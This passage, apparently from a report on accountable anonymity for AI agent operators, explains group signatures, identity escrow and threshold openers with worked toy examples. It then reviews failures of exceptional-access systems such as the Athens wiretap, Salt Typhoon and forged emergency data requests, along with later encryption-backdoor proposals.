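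2. **Signing.** For each order, the agent encrypts its tag with the opener's public key. It picks a fresh random number, say 4, and calculates 5 to the power 4, which is 4. It also calculates 8 to the power 4, which is 2, and multiplies this by the tag to get 20. The encrypted tag is the pair (4, 20). The agent attaches it to the order, with a proof that the pair contains a certified tag and that the agent knows the private number behind it.
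3. **Checking.** The shop tests the proof using the public keys of the issuer and the opener, without contacting either.
4. **Opening.** After a court order, the shop sends the pair to the opener. The opener raises 4 to the power of its private key, 6, and gets 2. It divides 20 by 2 and gets 10. The issuer looks up tag 10 and finds the consultant.

The shop learns only that some certified member signed the order and that the opener can find out which one. If the agent places another order with 7 as the random number, the pair is (17, 5), and the shop cannot tell that it contains the same tag as (4, 20). The opener learns the tags in the orders it receives, but in this version it needs the issuer's records to turn a tag into a name. Kilian and Petrank note that this dependence on the issuer can be a weakness or a protection. If the issuer has closed or refuses to help, nobody can recover the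 name, but a dishonest opener also cannot identify anyone alone.

### A proof about an unread name

A zero-knowledge proof shows someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the shop wants to be sure that the agent knows the private number behind the tag in (4, 20). The agent makes a throwaway pair, (2, 14), by the same method, using a random private number, 9, and a random encryption number, 2. It sends the pair to the shop, which tosses a coin.

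- **Heads:** The agent reveals the 9 and the 2. The shop repeats the calculation and checks that it gets (2, 14).
- **Tails:** The agent reveals two sums, 9 + 3 = 12 and 2 + 4 = 6. The shop makes a pair from 12 and 6 and gets (8, 4). This should equal the throwaway pair multiplied by the real one. It does, since 2 × 4 is 8, and 14 × 20 is 280, which is 4 modulo 23.

An agent that could answer both heads and tails would know the private number, because 12 − 9 is 3, and the encryption number, because 6 − 2 is 4. An agent that doesn't know them can prepare for heads or for tails but not for both, so it fails half the time. After 20 rounds, each with a new throwaway pair, it has about one chance in a million of passing.

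The shop learns nothing about the 3, because it sees either the 9 or the 12 and never both. The sums are remainders after division by 22, so every value is equally likely. The shop could even have invented the exchange by choosing the answers 12 and 6 first and then calculating a throwaway pair to fit them, so a court would not believe its record of the coin tosses. Practical schemes therefore replace the coin with a hash function, which turns the text of the order and all the throwaway pairs into an unpredictable string of bits. Anyone can recalculate the bits later, so the proof becomes a signature on that order. A cheat could privately try many sets of throwaway pairs until one gave favourable bits, so a signature needs more than a hundred rounds, or a method that gives the same certainty in one.

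The agent must also prove that the issuer certified the tag, or it could encrypt one it had just made up. Kilian and Petrank explain that general methods would let it encrypt a signed certificate and prove that the opener would find a valid signature inside, but that these methods are completely impractical. In their own scheme, a certificate consists of two numbers, a and b. Raising both to the same fixed power gives results that differ by a public constant, and a raised to that power contains the member's name. Only the issuer can find such pairs. The member splits a and b into random factors and commits to them, and the verifier chooses one of five tests, each of which reveals too little to identify the member. A false certificate fails at least one test, so each round has at least a one-in-five chance of catching a cheat. After 100 rounds, a cheat's chance of escaping detection is about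 one in five billion.

### What Clipper's receiver could not do

A proof of this kind fixes the flaw that Blaze found in Clipper. Clipper's receiving chip lacked the secret it needed to check the escrowed key, so it had to rely on a short checksum. The shop needs no secret because it can test the proof with the opener's public key, which does not let it decrypt the tag. If the signature has 128 rounds, a forger who guesses has about a 1 in 2^128 chance on each try.

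The simpler check in Lotus Notes worked because the receiver already knew the escrowed bits. The shop doesn't know the name, so it needs a zero-knowledge proof. By 1998 cryptographers had also published ways to prove that a user had escrowed a message key correctly, but Clipper's designers had finished several years earlier.

The proof covers everything up to the issuer's certificate and nothing before it, so it does not detect straw operators.

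### Three guarantees and who can break them

Cryptographers describe what a group signature should guarantee with three main properties:

- **Unlinkability** means that nobody except the opener can tell whether two signatures came from the same member.
- **Traceability** means that the opener can trace every valid signature to a member.
- **Non-frameability** means that nobody, including the issuer and the opener, can make an innocent member appear to have signed.

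*Foundations of Group Signatures* (Bellare, Micciancio and Warinschi, 2003) formally defined anonymity and traceability for a group with fixed membership. A second *Foundations of Group Signatures* (Bellare, Shi and Zhang, 2004) extended this work to groups that people join over time, as the operators of AI agents would. In the extended model, the guarantees depend on which authority is corrupt.

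| Corrupt party | Unlinkability | Traceability | Non-frameability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opener | Fails, because it can read the tag in any signature it obtains | Fails if it refuses to open | Holds if it must prove each result |
| Issuer | Holds, because it cannot decrypt the tags | Fails, because it can certify tags that belong to nobody | Holds if members choose their own private numbers and sign for their tags |
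| Both | Fails | Fails | Holds on the same conditions |

A dishonest opener could decrypt tag 10 and announce tag 17. To prevent this, later schemes require the opener to publish a proof of correct decryption that anyone can check. A corrupt opener can still protect a friend by not decrypting the tag.

Framing means holding somebody responsible for another person's signature. An early scheme by Chen and Pedersen, of Aarhus University, protected members against it unconditionally, however much computing power the framer had. Other schemes gave members no protection. In the parking-garage scheme, the issuer creates the whole certificate and can therefore impersonate any driver. Kilian and Petrank advise destroying the issuer's secret data after it issues the last certificate, which would not suit a registry that admits new agents every day. They also say that, because of this weakness, the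 opener can determine who entered but cannot prove it. In a murder case, the police would have a lead, but the defence could argue that the driver had been framed. Kilian and Petrank sketched a repair, and warned that they had no formal proofs for any of their schemes, whose security claims rest on "Well, it sure looks to us that...".

Even if the issuer never sees a member's private number, it can lie about whose tag is whose. To prevent this, the member signs a statement when joining that tag 10 is his, using a separate key that he already had. Someone still has to vouch for that key, and a corrupt registry that could obtain a key in the name of an innocent person in Leeds could sign the statement for her. Krenn, Samelin and Slamanig (2025) returned to this weakness in *Foundations of Dynamic Group Signatures* and examined which guarantees still hold when the issuer and the opener share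 no trusted record of who registered, and when each may be malicious independently of the other.

An innocent member may need the opener's help too. In some anonymous messaging systems, everyone except the sender can prove that they did not send a message, so an investigator can find the sender by elimination. Von Ahn, Bortz and colleagues note in *Selectively Traceable Anonymity* (2006) that this is impossible with group signatures that meet the strictest definition of anonymity, because members cannot prove that they did not sign. A falsely suspected operator can therefore clear himself only by asking the opener to open the signature.

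Full unlinkability would also have made it harder for the shop to recognize and block a customer. The shop knew heron-41 as one customer with sixty orders, and could have blocked that customer at any time. With a plain group signature, it could not have told whether the orders came from one customer or sixty without asking the opener about each one.

### Conditions attached to the name

Anonymous credentials avoid this problem with pairwise pseudonyms. The user can prove to one organisation that she has a credential from another without revealing the pseudonym she uses with the other. *An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation* (Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, 2001) presented a practical version in which a user could show the same credential any number of times without returning to the issuer, and nobody could link the showings.

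The user and the verifier can agree for each transaction whether anybody may later recover the name. If so, they write down the conditions, and the user's software mixes this text into the encryption. The shop and heron-41 might agree on "an English court has found a serious case of fraud over this order". The revocation manager, acting as the opener, receives the text with the encrypted name. If the shop has changed a word, the manager's calculation shows a mismatch. The parties can also agree to make only the user's pseudonym with the issuing organisation recoverable.

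This prevents the shop from changing the terms after the sale. Clipper's users had no such protection against changes to the release procedures. The manager, however, can decrypt the name without checking the text or reading the conditions, and Camenisch and Lysyanskaya describe him as someone the users trust not to misuse this ability.

They also tried to discourage people from lending credentials. In their system, organisations publish each user's secrets in encrypted form, and the user's master key decrypts them all. Anyone who lends the master key so that a friend can use one credential lends every credential. A variant adds an outside secret, such as the key to the user's bank account. This would deter a respectable person from registering a stranger's agent for a fee. It would do little to stop someone with nothing to lose, or a straw operator who keeps the master key and runs the signing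 software for the stranger. It also would not stop a thief who registers with someone else's passport, because the passport's owner never has the key.

For one kind of misuse, no opener is necessary. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya describe credentials for a single use, such as digital coins. When the user spends one, the shop sends a random number, and the user's software multiplies it by a secret, adds a second secret, and returns the result. Suppose that the secrets are 3 and 8. If the shop sends 5, the answer is 23, which could come from many pairs of secrets. If the user spends the same coin elsewhere and the other shop sends 9, the answer is 35. The answers differ by 12 and the random numbers by 4, so the first secret is 3. The two answers are points on a straight line, as in Shamir's secret sharing. (In the real system the second secret is much larger, so that a single answer hides the first.)

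No official can abuse this power or refuse to use it, because the user's own second payment reveals the secret. But the method works only when software can recognise the forbidden act, such as spending a coin twice. Software cannot tell a genuine photograph of broken headphones from a false one, so the shop needs a judge and an opener.

### Several openers

In the scheme above, several people can easily replace the single opener, because they can open a tag without assembling the private key. Suppose two holders have shares 2 and 4, which add up to the opener's key, 6. To open the pair (4, 20), one calculates 4 to the power 2, which is 16, and the other calculates 4 to the power 4, which is 3 modulo 23. Multiplying the results gives 48, which is 2 modulo 23, the same number the single opener obtained. Dividing 20 by 2 gives the tag. As in threshold decryption of messages, the holders reveal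 one tag and keep their shares secret.

If the holders have Shamir's shares instead, any k of n can do this. Unlinkability then survives up to k − 1 corrupt holders. Traceability requires k willing holders, so n − k + 1 can block an opening by refusing (three in a 3-of-5 scheme). Non-frameability does not change, because it never depended on an honest opener. As with keys, adding holders does not protect against an authority that can command k of them.

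von Ahn and colleagues call the rule about who must agree a tracing policy. One of their examples gives shares to every member of a legislature and requires a majority, which would have been 51 US senators or 324 of the 646 members of the House of Commons at the time. Openers like these could not act in secret. They would also be a poor choice for a dispute over £5,400, and a governing party with a majority could unmask its critics by a vote.

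Von Ahn and colleagues also describe a case in which the verifier has no incentive to check the signature. Someone who receives an interesting anonymous email will read it even if it has no group signature, so senders will soon stop signing. They therefore propose that the computers relaying a message should refuse to forward it without a zero-knowledge proof that it contains a valid signature. They estimate that such a proof needs about 6,000 bits for each elementary operation in checking the signature, and that a check takes around a million operations. That is 750 megabytes per message, and they say the method only shows what is possible in principle.

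### Openers who never learn the name

In the example with two holders, both see the tag they open. In *Revocable Anonymity* (2006), the German researchers Köpsell, Wendolsky and Federrath proposed a scheme that prevents this. They designed it for services that hide a web user's address by passing traffic through several independently run servers. The European Parliament had just approved a law requiring telecommunication companies to store connection data for at least six months. The researchers wanted a way to trace individual messages under a court order without storing everybody's data.

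When a user logs in, she picks a pseudonym, encrypts her internet address with the operators' joint public key, and asks a third party to certify that the two belong together. The third party must not see the pseudonym, so it signs blind, as Chaum's bank signed coins. To deter cheating, it can ask for many disguised versions of the certificate, have her reveal all but one, and sign the remaining one if the others are correct. With 100 versions, a user who falsifies one of them has a 1% chance of getting it signed.

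The user signs her messages with a group signature, and a checkpoint after the last server drops unsigned messages. If a court order covers a message, k of the operators open its signature and get the pseudonym and certificate. They jointly convert the encrypted address, without decrypting it, into a form that only the police can read. The police decrypt it and check that the user signed a statement accepting the pseudonym. The operators know which message caused the request but not who sent it, and the police cannot read any address without the operators.

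One weak point is the court order, which the scheme represents as a rule that marks messages as suspicious or good based on their destination or content. The researchers leave open how anyone decides this. The checkpoint would apply the rule to every message, and the software could not distinguish an order for one threatening email from an order for all visitors to a banned newspaper. Only the judge and operators willing to refuse could therefore protect against function creep. Köpsell and colleagues recommend that people, not an automatic process, trigger each opening.

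They also reject the term "back door", because the scheme is public and no single party can use it alone. They had reason to care about the word, because The Register, a technology news site, had reported that AN.ON, an anonymity service their universities helped to develop, was "back-doored". AN.ON had no opener, but in 2003 the German federal police obtained a court order that made its operators record visits to a particular website, and the operators added this function to the software. A higher court later suspended the order. A court can therefore still reach a system without an escrow of names, but the order could expose only future visitors, while an escrow also exposes past ones.

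### What people built

The papers on identity escrow are almost entirely about designs. None of those described here reports an opener recovering a name for a real investigation, so they offer no evidence on how often openers would be careless, corrupt or slow.

Direct anonymous attestation, the best-known relative of group signatures in wide use, has no opener. It became part of the standard for security chips in personal computers in the 2000s, and it lets a chip prove that it is genuine without revealing which chip it is. In *A Short Anonymously Revocable Group Signature Scheme from Decision Linear Assumption*, Nakanishi and Funabiki describe the manager's ability to violate members' anonymity as the problem, and cite a remedy by Ernie Brickell and Jiangtao Li that has no opener. In such a system, a verifier can put an offending signature on a list, and later visitors must prove that they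 did not make it. This keeps the offender out, which would be enough for the parking garage on most nights, but the shop could not get its money back because the offender stays anonymous.

Recent proposals for AI agents use parts of this work. Chan and colleagues define identity binding as checking an identity and linking it to an agent or its actions, and stress that the link need not be public. A counterparty might learn only that a real person is responsible for the agent. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* cites the schemes of Kilian and Petrank, Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, Köpsell and von Ahn as predecessors. China's divided register, by contrast, has no mathematical barrier between its two agencies.

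The same paper discusses whether an agent should sign once per session, per request or per message. More signatures give a court better evidence, but if they all carry the same identifier, each service can also assemble a longer record of what the agent did. A group signature would let an agent sign every message without creating such a record, but the service would then need the opener even to learn that two complaints concerned the same agent.

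## Exceptional access after Clipper, 2004 to 2026

Clipper and key recovery ended before many people used them, so the arguments about how they would fail were mostly forecasts. Telephone companies went on building ways for the police to listen to calls, and internet companies set up offices to answer police requests for customer records. Neither uses escrowed keys, because the company can already read what it hands over. But both give outsiders access to private information on stated conditions, and some of these arrangements have failed publicly.

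### Athens, 2004 to 2005

For seven months, someone tapped the mobile phones of about 100 people in Greece, including the prime minister, his wife, several ministers, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs the operation from testimony to a parliamentary committee.

The victims were all customers of Vodafone Greece, which used Ericsson switches, the computers that connect calls. These switches can contain a subsystem for lawful wiretaps, which copies a suspect's calls and sends them to a police line. The company's staff enter each court order in a separate management program, so an audit can compare those orders with the switch's active taps. A tap with no matching order is probably illegal.

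Vodafone had not bought the management program. A routine upgrade in 2003 nevertheless put the wiretap subsystem on its switches, so the network could tap calls but had no list of orders to compare with the taps. In August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, the intruders changed 29 blocks of software on three running switches. Their code started taps directly, sent the copied calls to fourteen prepaid phones the intruders had registered, and kept the tapped numbers in a hidden part of the switch's memory. Typing six spaces after a harmless command turned off the switch's log, so the intruders could change the tapped numbers without leaving a trace. Encryption did not protect the victims, because the network encrypted calls only between each phone and the nearest base station.

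The intruders accidentally exposed themselves on 24 January 2005, when an update to their software prevented some text messages from arriving. The switch generated a failure report, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate. Ericsson's engineers found the tapped numbers in a stored copy of the switch's memory, and then found the intruders' code, which was equivalent to about 6,500 lines.

Ericsson told Vodafone about the software on 4 March, and Vodafone removed it within days. The removal almost certainly warned the intruders, who could switch off their phones before the police located them. Vodafone then lost much of the remaining evidence through routine housekeeping. An upgrade wiped the access logs on two servers, the company destroyed visitor books after six months, and the switches' own logs went back only five days. The Greek communications privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million.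 When Prevelakis and Spinellis published their account, nobody knew who the intruders were or whether an insider had helped them.

Spinellis's *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* reports Blaze's view that built-in interception features are inviting targets, and Bellovin's that logging and procedure also matter. The Athens case supports both points. The interception feature made the taps much easier, and it was dangerous even though Vodafone had no lawful use for it at the time. But the intruders also needed a company that kept few logs and did not examine the ones it had.

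### Salt Typhoon, 2024 to 2026

Salt Typhoon is a hacking group that the US government links to China. The FBI began investigating its intrusions into American telephone and internet companies in the late spring of 2024. According to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025), the group got into at least nine US providers and dozens abroad. At several US companies it reached the "lawful intercept" systems, which hold police requests for wiretaps. Private researchers found that it had compromised Cisco network equipment at some targets.

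The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said in a joint statement that the hackers took customers' call records, the private communications of a limited number of people who were mostly in government or politics, and some of the information covered by court-ordered requests. The Record reports that the hackers intercepted audio and text in some cases and targeted officials from both presidential campaigns.

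The Salt Typhoon hacks are weaker evidence against wiretap systems than they may appear. In December 2024 a senior FBI official told reporters that the group had "much broader" aims and that the wiretap systems were only one of several targets, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). Telephone companies keep call records for their own purposes, so the hackers could have stolen those even without a wiretap system. But the wiretap requests exist only because the wiretap system does, and a foreign intelligence service could use them to learn which of its agents American investigators are watching and warn them.

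T-Mobile found the intruders early. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) describes how T-Mobile's staff searched for suspicious activity for months, until the head of cybersecurity and three colleagues went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable of a compromised system. Other companies had more trouble, and US officials said in December 2024 that the hackers probably still had access to telecommunications systems. In August 2025, CISA (2025) and its partners warned again about long-term access, based on investigations in several countries.

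In August 2026 a congressional inquiry found that three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept equipment, data-centre space and network connections in the United States despite federal restrictions. One of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers (DiMolfetta 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*). Chinese experts rejected the allegations as baseless in the state newspaper Global Times (Chen 2026, *US Congress 'Salt Typhoon' report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence*). Traffic crossing a network does not prove that the network's owner took part in the hacking. That November, Gallagher (2026) reported in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* that the government had been warned four years earlier that weaknesses in the national networks had created a "perilous" situation.

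### Forged emergency requests

American technology companies usually require a subpoena or a search warrant before giving customer data to the police. Emergency data requests, which require neither, are meant for cases of imminent danger, such as a kidnapping. KrebsOnSecurity (2022) explains that any police force can make one, and that hackers had begun sending forged requests from police email accounts they had broken into. Bloomberg reported that Meta, Apple, Google and Twitter were among the companies deceived. According to a summary by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, criminals used the data to hack the victims' accounts and to extort women and minors.

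Forging requests became a business. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) describes a criminal who claimed to control government email accounts from more than 25 countries, another who sold stolen subpoenas as templates, and a third who taught the method for $100. TechSpot reports that a member of one group claimed in a Wired interview that the group had made as many as 500 such requests and earned more than $18,000 in a single month. He may have exaggerated these figures, but Wired also obtained documents and recordings from the group.

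A forged request for customer data can succeed without a stolen account. 404 Media reports that Verizon gave a stalker his victim's address and phone logs, and that he then drove with a knife to where he thought the victim lived. He had sent the request from an ordinary Proton Mail address. EFF adds that the request lacked a form the state requires for search warrants, and that the police department he named had no officer by the name he gave.

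Other forgeries are harder to detect. In March 2024 a criminal posted photographs of a forged request he had sent to PayPal. It described a supposed child trafficking investigation and included a case number and a legal code. PayPal refused it. The FBI advises companies to look for altered signatures and logos, check that the cited law belongs to the country making the request, and contact the authority named in it. But contacting the authority helps only if the company finds the contact details independently. Wired's material includes recordings of staff at Amazon and another company who phoned to confirm a request and reached the forgers.

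Even a careful company will sometimes make a mistake, and a forger can keep trying. If every company rejects 95% of forged requests and a forger asks twenty companies about the same person, the chance that at least one of them answers is 64%. The volume of requests also makes careful checking harder. Google received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement agencies in 2016, or about 76 a day.

Forged requests are the closest precedent for what could go wrong with a register of AI agent operators. The forgers mostly wanted what a register would hold, the name and address behind an account. They persuaded a clerk that they were entitled to it, without breaking any encryption or stealing a database. Abelson and colleagues had feared this in 1997, when they described the problem of authenticating requests from thousands of police forces within two hours.

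### Officials who look people up

Police databases have also failed because authorised users misused them. *How might Driver Licensing and Vehicle Registration evolve* (2022), a paper on digital driving licences, notes that police forces have disciplined or dismissed many officers for looking up people they were dating or attracted to. In 2015 a court jailed a special constable in Lanark, Scotland, for 15 months. He had found young women's personal details in confidential police systems, stalked the women and passed some of the details to friends.

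Requiring a judge's approval does not stop an official who is willing to forge it. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park et al., 2018) cites a Brooklyn prosecutor arrested in 2016 for eavesdropping on a love interest. The prosecutor had allegedly kept the wiretap going for about a year by forging judges' signatures. The case combines insider misuse with forged orders, which the telephone company had no way to tell from real ones.

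Such cases can't show how common the misuse is, because people rarely find out that an officer has looked them up. People rarely find out about legal demands either, which is why Trujillo (2026) calls *A List of ICE Subpoenas to Tech Companies* a likely undercount.

### Where the failures came from

An access system can fail because somebody holds valuable secrets, because somebody misjudges a request, or because the access is secret and nobody notices the abuse. Most of the cases involve more than one of these causes.

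| Case | Holding secrets | Judging requests | Secrecy of access | Would it affect a register of names? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athens | Main cause: the switches could tap any call | No request to judge | Let the taps run for seven months | Partly: intruders could read the file, but there are no calls to hear |
| Salt Typhoon | Main cause: companies stored records and wiretap requests | No request to judge | Made the list of requests valuable | Yes, including the list of pending orders |
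| Forged emergency requests | Companies had the data for their own use | Main cause | Victims had no chance to object | Yes, almost unchanged |
| Police lookups | Officers could search without asking anyone | No outside check | Main reason it continued | Yes, by the registry's own staff |
| Brooklyn prosecutor | Minor | Nobody recognised the forged orders | Let it run for about a year | Yes, if the registry cannot verify orders |

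Secrecy causes fewer problems for a register that warns operators before it discloses their names. If somebody forged a court order for the name of heron-41's operator, the consultant in Toronto would receive a warning, and his lawyer could check with the court in Leeds and find that no such case existed. An emergency procedure without a warning would remove this protection.

A warning does not help when a hacker copies the file or a clerk reads it, because neither makes a request. A registry also creates a second sensitive list, of the operators whom courts and police have asked about. That list would be as useful to an operator under secret criminal investigation as a list of wiretaps would be to a spy.

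### The second debate over encryption

From about 2011, Apple, WhatsApp and others began to encrypt phones and messages so that the companies could not read them. The police could no longer get the content by serving an order on the company, and officials again asked for exceptional access, a built-in way for a government to read encrypted data without the user's help. In 2015 the eleven experts who had criticised key recovery in 1997, together with four others, replied in *Keys Under Doormats*.

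"Keys Under Doormats" (2015) concluded that mandatory access would do more damage than it would have done twenty years earlier. More of the economy depended on the internet, which was already insecure. Developers had adopted forward secrecy to limit what a stolen key could expose, and the mandate would force them to undo that. It would also interact unpredictably with millions of apps and globally connected services.

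The argument soon moved to court. In December 2015 a couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI recovered a locked iPhone one of them had used for work. A four-digit passcode has only 10,000 possibilities, but the phone could erase its data after ten wrong guesses. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove this limit, and Apple refused.

The government had about as strong a case as it could hope for. The user was dead, his employer owned the phone and consented, a judge had approved the search, and the FBI asked for help with one device. Apple replied that the software the FBI wanted could unlock other phones, and that once it existed, other police forces and governments would demand it. Apple would also have had to sign the software with the key that iPhones use to recognise genuine updates, and people who fear that an update may be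 a police tool have a reason not to install it. The FBI dropped the case in March after an outside party unlocked the phone, so no court settled whether Apple had to comply.

That outcome illustrates an argument for regulated access that *Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors* (Kleppmann, 2021) makes from a cryptographer's point of view. When police have no official means of access, they exploit undisclosed software flaws instead, without accountability. Kleppmann argues that an explicit mechanism with safeguards would do less harm, provided that nobody could use it for undetectable mass surveillance. The police also have a strong practical argument, because encryption now defeats nearly all of the American wiretaps that encounter it, and a judge's approval often no longer gives them the content.

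In 2018 a committee of the US National Academies took neither side and drew up questions for evaluating any proposal. Two detailed proposals appeared the same year. Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft, suggested one for locked phones:

1. The phone encrypts its own passcode with the manufacturer's public key and stores the result.
2. Police who have the phone and a warrant read out the encrypted passcode and send it to the manufacturer.
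3. The manufacturer decrypts it in a secure facility and returns the passcode.
4. When the police use it, the phone permanently locks itself into a read-only state, so that they cannot alter the evidence and the owner can see that somebody has opened it.

This limits mass surveillance, since the police must seize each phone before they can read it. But the private key would be very valuable, and the manufacturer's staff would have to use it constantly. The cryptographer Eran Tromer also found a way to trick the police into obtaining a stolen phone's passcode for a criminal. The criminal builds a fake phone that displays the stolen phone's encrypted passcode, and lets the police seize the fake. When the police obtain the passcode and enter it, the fake transmits it to the criminal. Frankel and Yung had exploited the same weakness in Clipper, which did not tie the escrowed secret to the device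 in front of the police.

The other proposal, by Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, was for live messages. A messaging company runs the directory that phones use to find each participant's encryption keys. Under a warrant, the company would add an investigator to the conversation and stop the app from notifying the others. The messages would stay encrypted, no cipher would be weakened, and nobody would hold a store of keys. The company would have to act separately for each target, which would limit the scale of surveillance.

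Critics called the extra participant a ghost. Users could no longer trust the app to show who was in a conversation, and anyone who took control of the company's servers could also add a ghost. Intruders did something similar in Athens, silently connecting a third phone to each call.

Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer point out in *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (2021) that recent prominent proposals often cover only devices, because requiring physical possession limits abuse. A working group convened by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, could not identify a reasonably promising approach for data in transit. Green and colleagues see some agreement, since parts of the law-enforcement community now accept that an access system should exist only if it can prevent mass surveillance. Some governments have acted without waiting for agreement. Australia passed a law in December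 2018 to compel companies to provide access, and Britain later issued an order to Apple.

### Making abuse leave a trace

Daniel Weitzner and Matthew Green, two of the four newcomers to *Keys Under Doormats*, later worked on systems that would make police access visible to the public. Both projects use a ledger, a public record that participants can add to but nobody can delete from.

Frankle and colleagues, including Weitzner, studied US court orders for electronic data. Judges often keep these orders secret and forbid the company to tell the customer. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, complained that courts forget to lift the secrecy, that companies have little reason to appeal, and that neither Congress nor the public can tell how much surveillance there is. Frankle and colleagues propose that each participant post a commitment, a sealed document that its author can open later.

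| Who posts | What they post | What anyone can check |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | A commitment to the order, and the date its secrecy ends | That an order exists and, after that date, what it contained |
| Police | A commitment to the request they send to the company, with a proof | That the request matches an order |
| Company | A commitment to the data it hands over, with a proof | That the data match the order and the request |

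A small example shows how sealed documents can match. Suppose a judge's order covers account number 4. She picks a random number, 7, and multiplies 2⁴ by 3⁷. Modulo 23, the two factors are 16 and 2, and their product is 9, which she posts. Any other account number could have produced 9 with a suitable random number (account 5 with the random number 0, for example), so the 9 reveals nothing about which account the order covers. With primes hundreds of digits long, the judge could not find another pair that gives the same result, so she cannot change the account later.

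The police receive the order and the judge's random number. They commit to the same account with their own random number, 2, and get 16 × 9, which is 6 modulo 23. Dividing the judge's commitment, 9, by 6 gives 13 modulo 23. The account number cancels out, leaving 3 to the power 5, where 5 is the difference between the two random numbers. The police give a zero-knowledge proof that they know the 5. If they had asked about a different account, some power of 2 would remain, and with large numbers they could not produce the proof. Frankle and colleagues use more general proofs, which can also hide which of the past month's orders a request relies on.

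The courts could publish totals without revealing any judge's figures. Each judge would split the number of orders she had issued into twelve random shares that add up to it, and send one to each of twelve appeals courts. Each appeals court would add up the shares it received, and the twelve sums would add up to the national total. A judge's figure would stay secret as long as at least one of the twelve courts' servers was uncompromised.

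This system would have made the Brooklyn prosecutor's forgeries difficult, because no judge had posted a matching order. It would do less about forged emergency requests, which have no court order to match. Frankle and colleagues also acknowledge a larger gap, which is that police and a company who collude can post nothing, or post false entries that agree with each other. A judge might notice if the evidence reached court, but someone stalking a love interest would not bring it there.

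Green and colleagues tried to close this gap by making decryption itself depend on the public entry. A stolen decryption key is especially dangerous because a thief can use it without leaving a trace, whereas a thief who uses a stolen signing key produces false certificates that somebody may find. In their design, no such master key exists for messages sent after a warrant:

1. The police ask a judge for a warrant, and the judge approves it.
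2. The police post a hidden form of the warrant on the ledger, with a proof that it obeys a public policy and whatever details the rules require them to disclose. The policy could limit the number of people under surveillance, for instance.
3. Each sender's app reads the latest entry and encrypts every message twice, once for the recipient and once for the police. The police can decrypt their copy only if the warrant covers that message, and otherwise learn nothing about its content.

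Everyone can see that the police have activated a warrant and check that it meets the policy, without necessarily learning who the target is. A corrupt judge who helped the police would still have to post the warrant and stay within the policy's limits. But people see only what the rules make public, so a warrant against a political opponent may look like any other entry. Criminals can also encrypt a message with their own software before sending it. Green and colleagues say they are testing whether safe escrow is possible, not proposing a system for use. Kaptchuk's *Abuse-Resistant Government Backdoors* calls deploying a backdoor without such protections "a recipe for disaster".

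Others have tried to limit abuse by making access laborious. *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler, 2019) proposes a scheme in which randomly chosen owners of other devices must help to unlock a phone. The police need the approval of a set of custodians to learn who these owners are, and then have to find them in person. The scheme resembles Blaze's, which also relies on strangers, except that here the police can find them. Green and colleagues object that police are unlikely to accept arbitrary obstacles in legitimate cases. The same objection applies to the partial escrow of the 1990s.

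### Names and the past

Police often want messages that a suspect sent before anyone suspected him, for example after an attack. Green and colleagues found that this is far harder than access to future messages. The sender cannot encrypt for a warrant that does not exist yet, and a thief could use a stolen master key to open everything without being traced. The alternative is witness encryption, which lets anyone who can prove a certain statement open a message, instead of anyone who has a key. The statement would be that a judge has approved a warrant covering the message and that the required notice is on the ledger. Cryptographers think that the strong form of witness encryption is unlikely to exist for statements in general. Green and colleagues proved that any system of this kind for past messages would imply the strong form for at least some related statements.

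Courts are nearly always asked to unmask an operator because of something its agent has already done. The shop in Leeds went to court after heron-41 had placed sixty orders, and an agent using identity escrow encrypts its operator's tag with each order, long before any dispute. A mathematical guarantee that nobody can recover the operator's name without a public entry would therefore face the same obstacle as a guarantee for old messages.

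Openers who share a key could instead agree to decrypt a tag only after they see the court's entry on a ledger. Any k of them could still break this rule in secret, but a single corrupt opener could not. Comparing the courts' entries with the registry's would expose some abuses. If courts posted 212 orders in a year and the registry posted 215 releases, three releases would need an explanation.

*Seldom* (2024), a design for an anonymity network that can selectively unmask users, adds a requirement that police lose their access if they abuse it and that users can see this happen. It also requires swift access in cases of imminent danger, which a forger could exploit in the same way as emergency data requests.

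None of these records would show a clerk opening the registry's file and telling a friend what it contains. To prevent that, the registry would have to keep the names encrypted under a key shared by several holders, so that its own staff could not read a name without the holders' cooperation.

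## Court orders against anonymous speakers and real-name registers, 2001 to 2026

Websites and internet providers already hold the names behind millions of pseudonyms, and courts, prosecutors and government agencies regularly order them to disclose some. Like the registry in Dublin, these companies know who their customers are, while the public does not. The requirements for getting a name vary widely. In the United States, a private plaintiff may have to warn the speaker and bring evidence to a judge, while an official may need only a signed form.

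### When a private party wants the name

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, including anonymous speech. The Supreme Court confirmed this for campaign leaflets in 1995. Companies that disliked what people wrote about them online under pseudonyms soon began suing "John Doe", a placeholder for an unknown defendant, and serving a subpoena (an order to produce evidence) on the website that had the writer's details. A company that wanted only the writer's name could drop the case after getting it.

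In 2001 a New Jersey appeals court responded with a test in *Dendrite v. Doe*. Dendrite, which sold software to drug companies, wanted to identify several people who had posted about it on a Yahoo message board. The court told judges to go through four steps before ordering disclosure:

1. **Notice.** The plaintiff must try to tell the speaker about the subpoena, and then wait long enough for him to oppose it. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, this includes posting a message on the board where he wrote.
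2. **Statements.** The plaintiff must identify the exact words it objects to.
3. **Evidence.** The plaintiff must have a valid legal claim and produce evidence for each element of it. In a defamation case, these include falsehood and harm.
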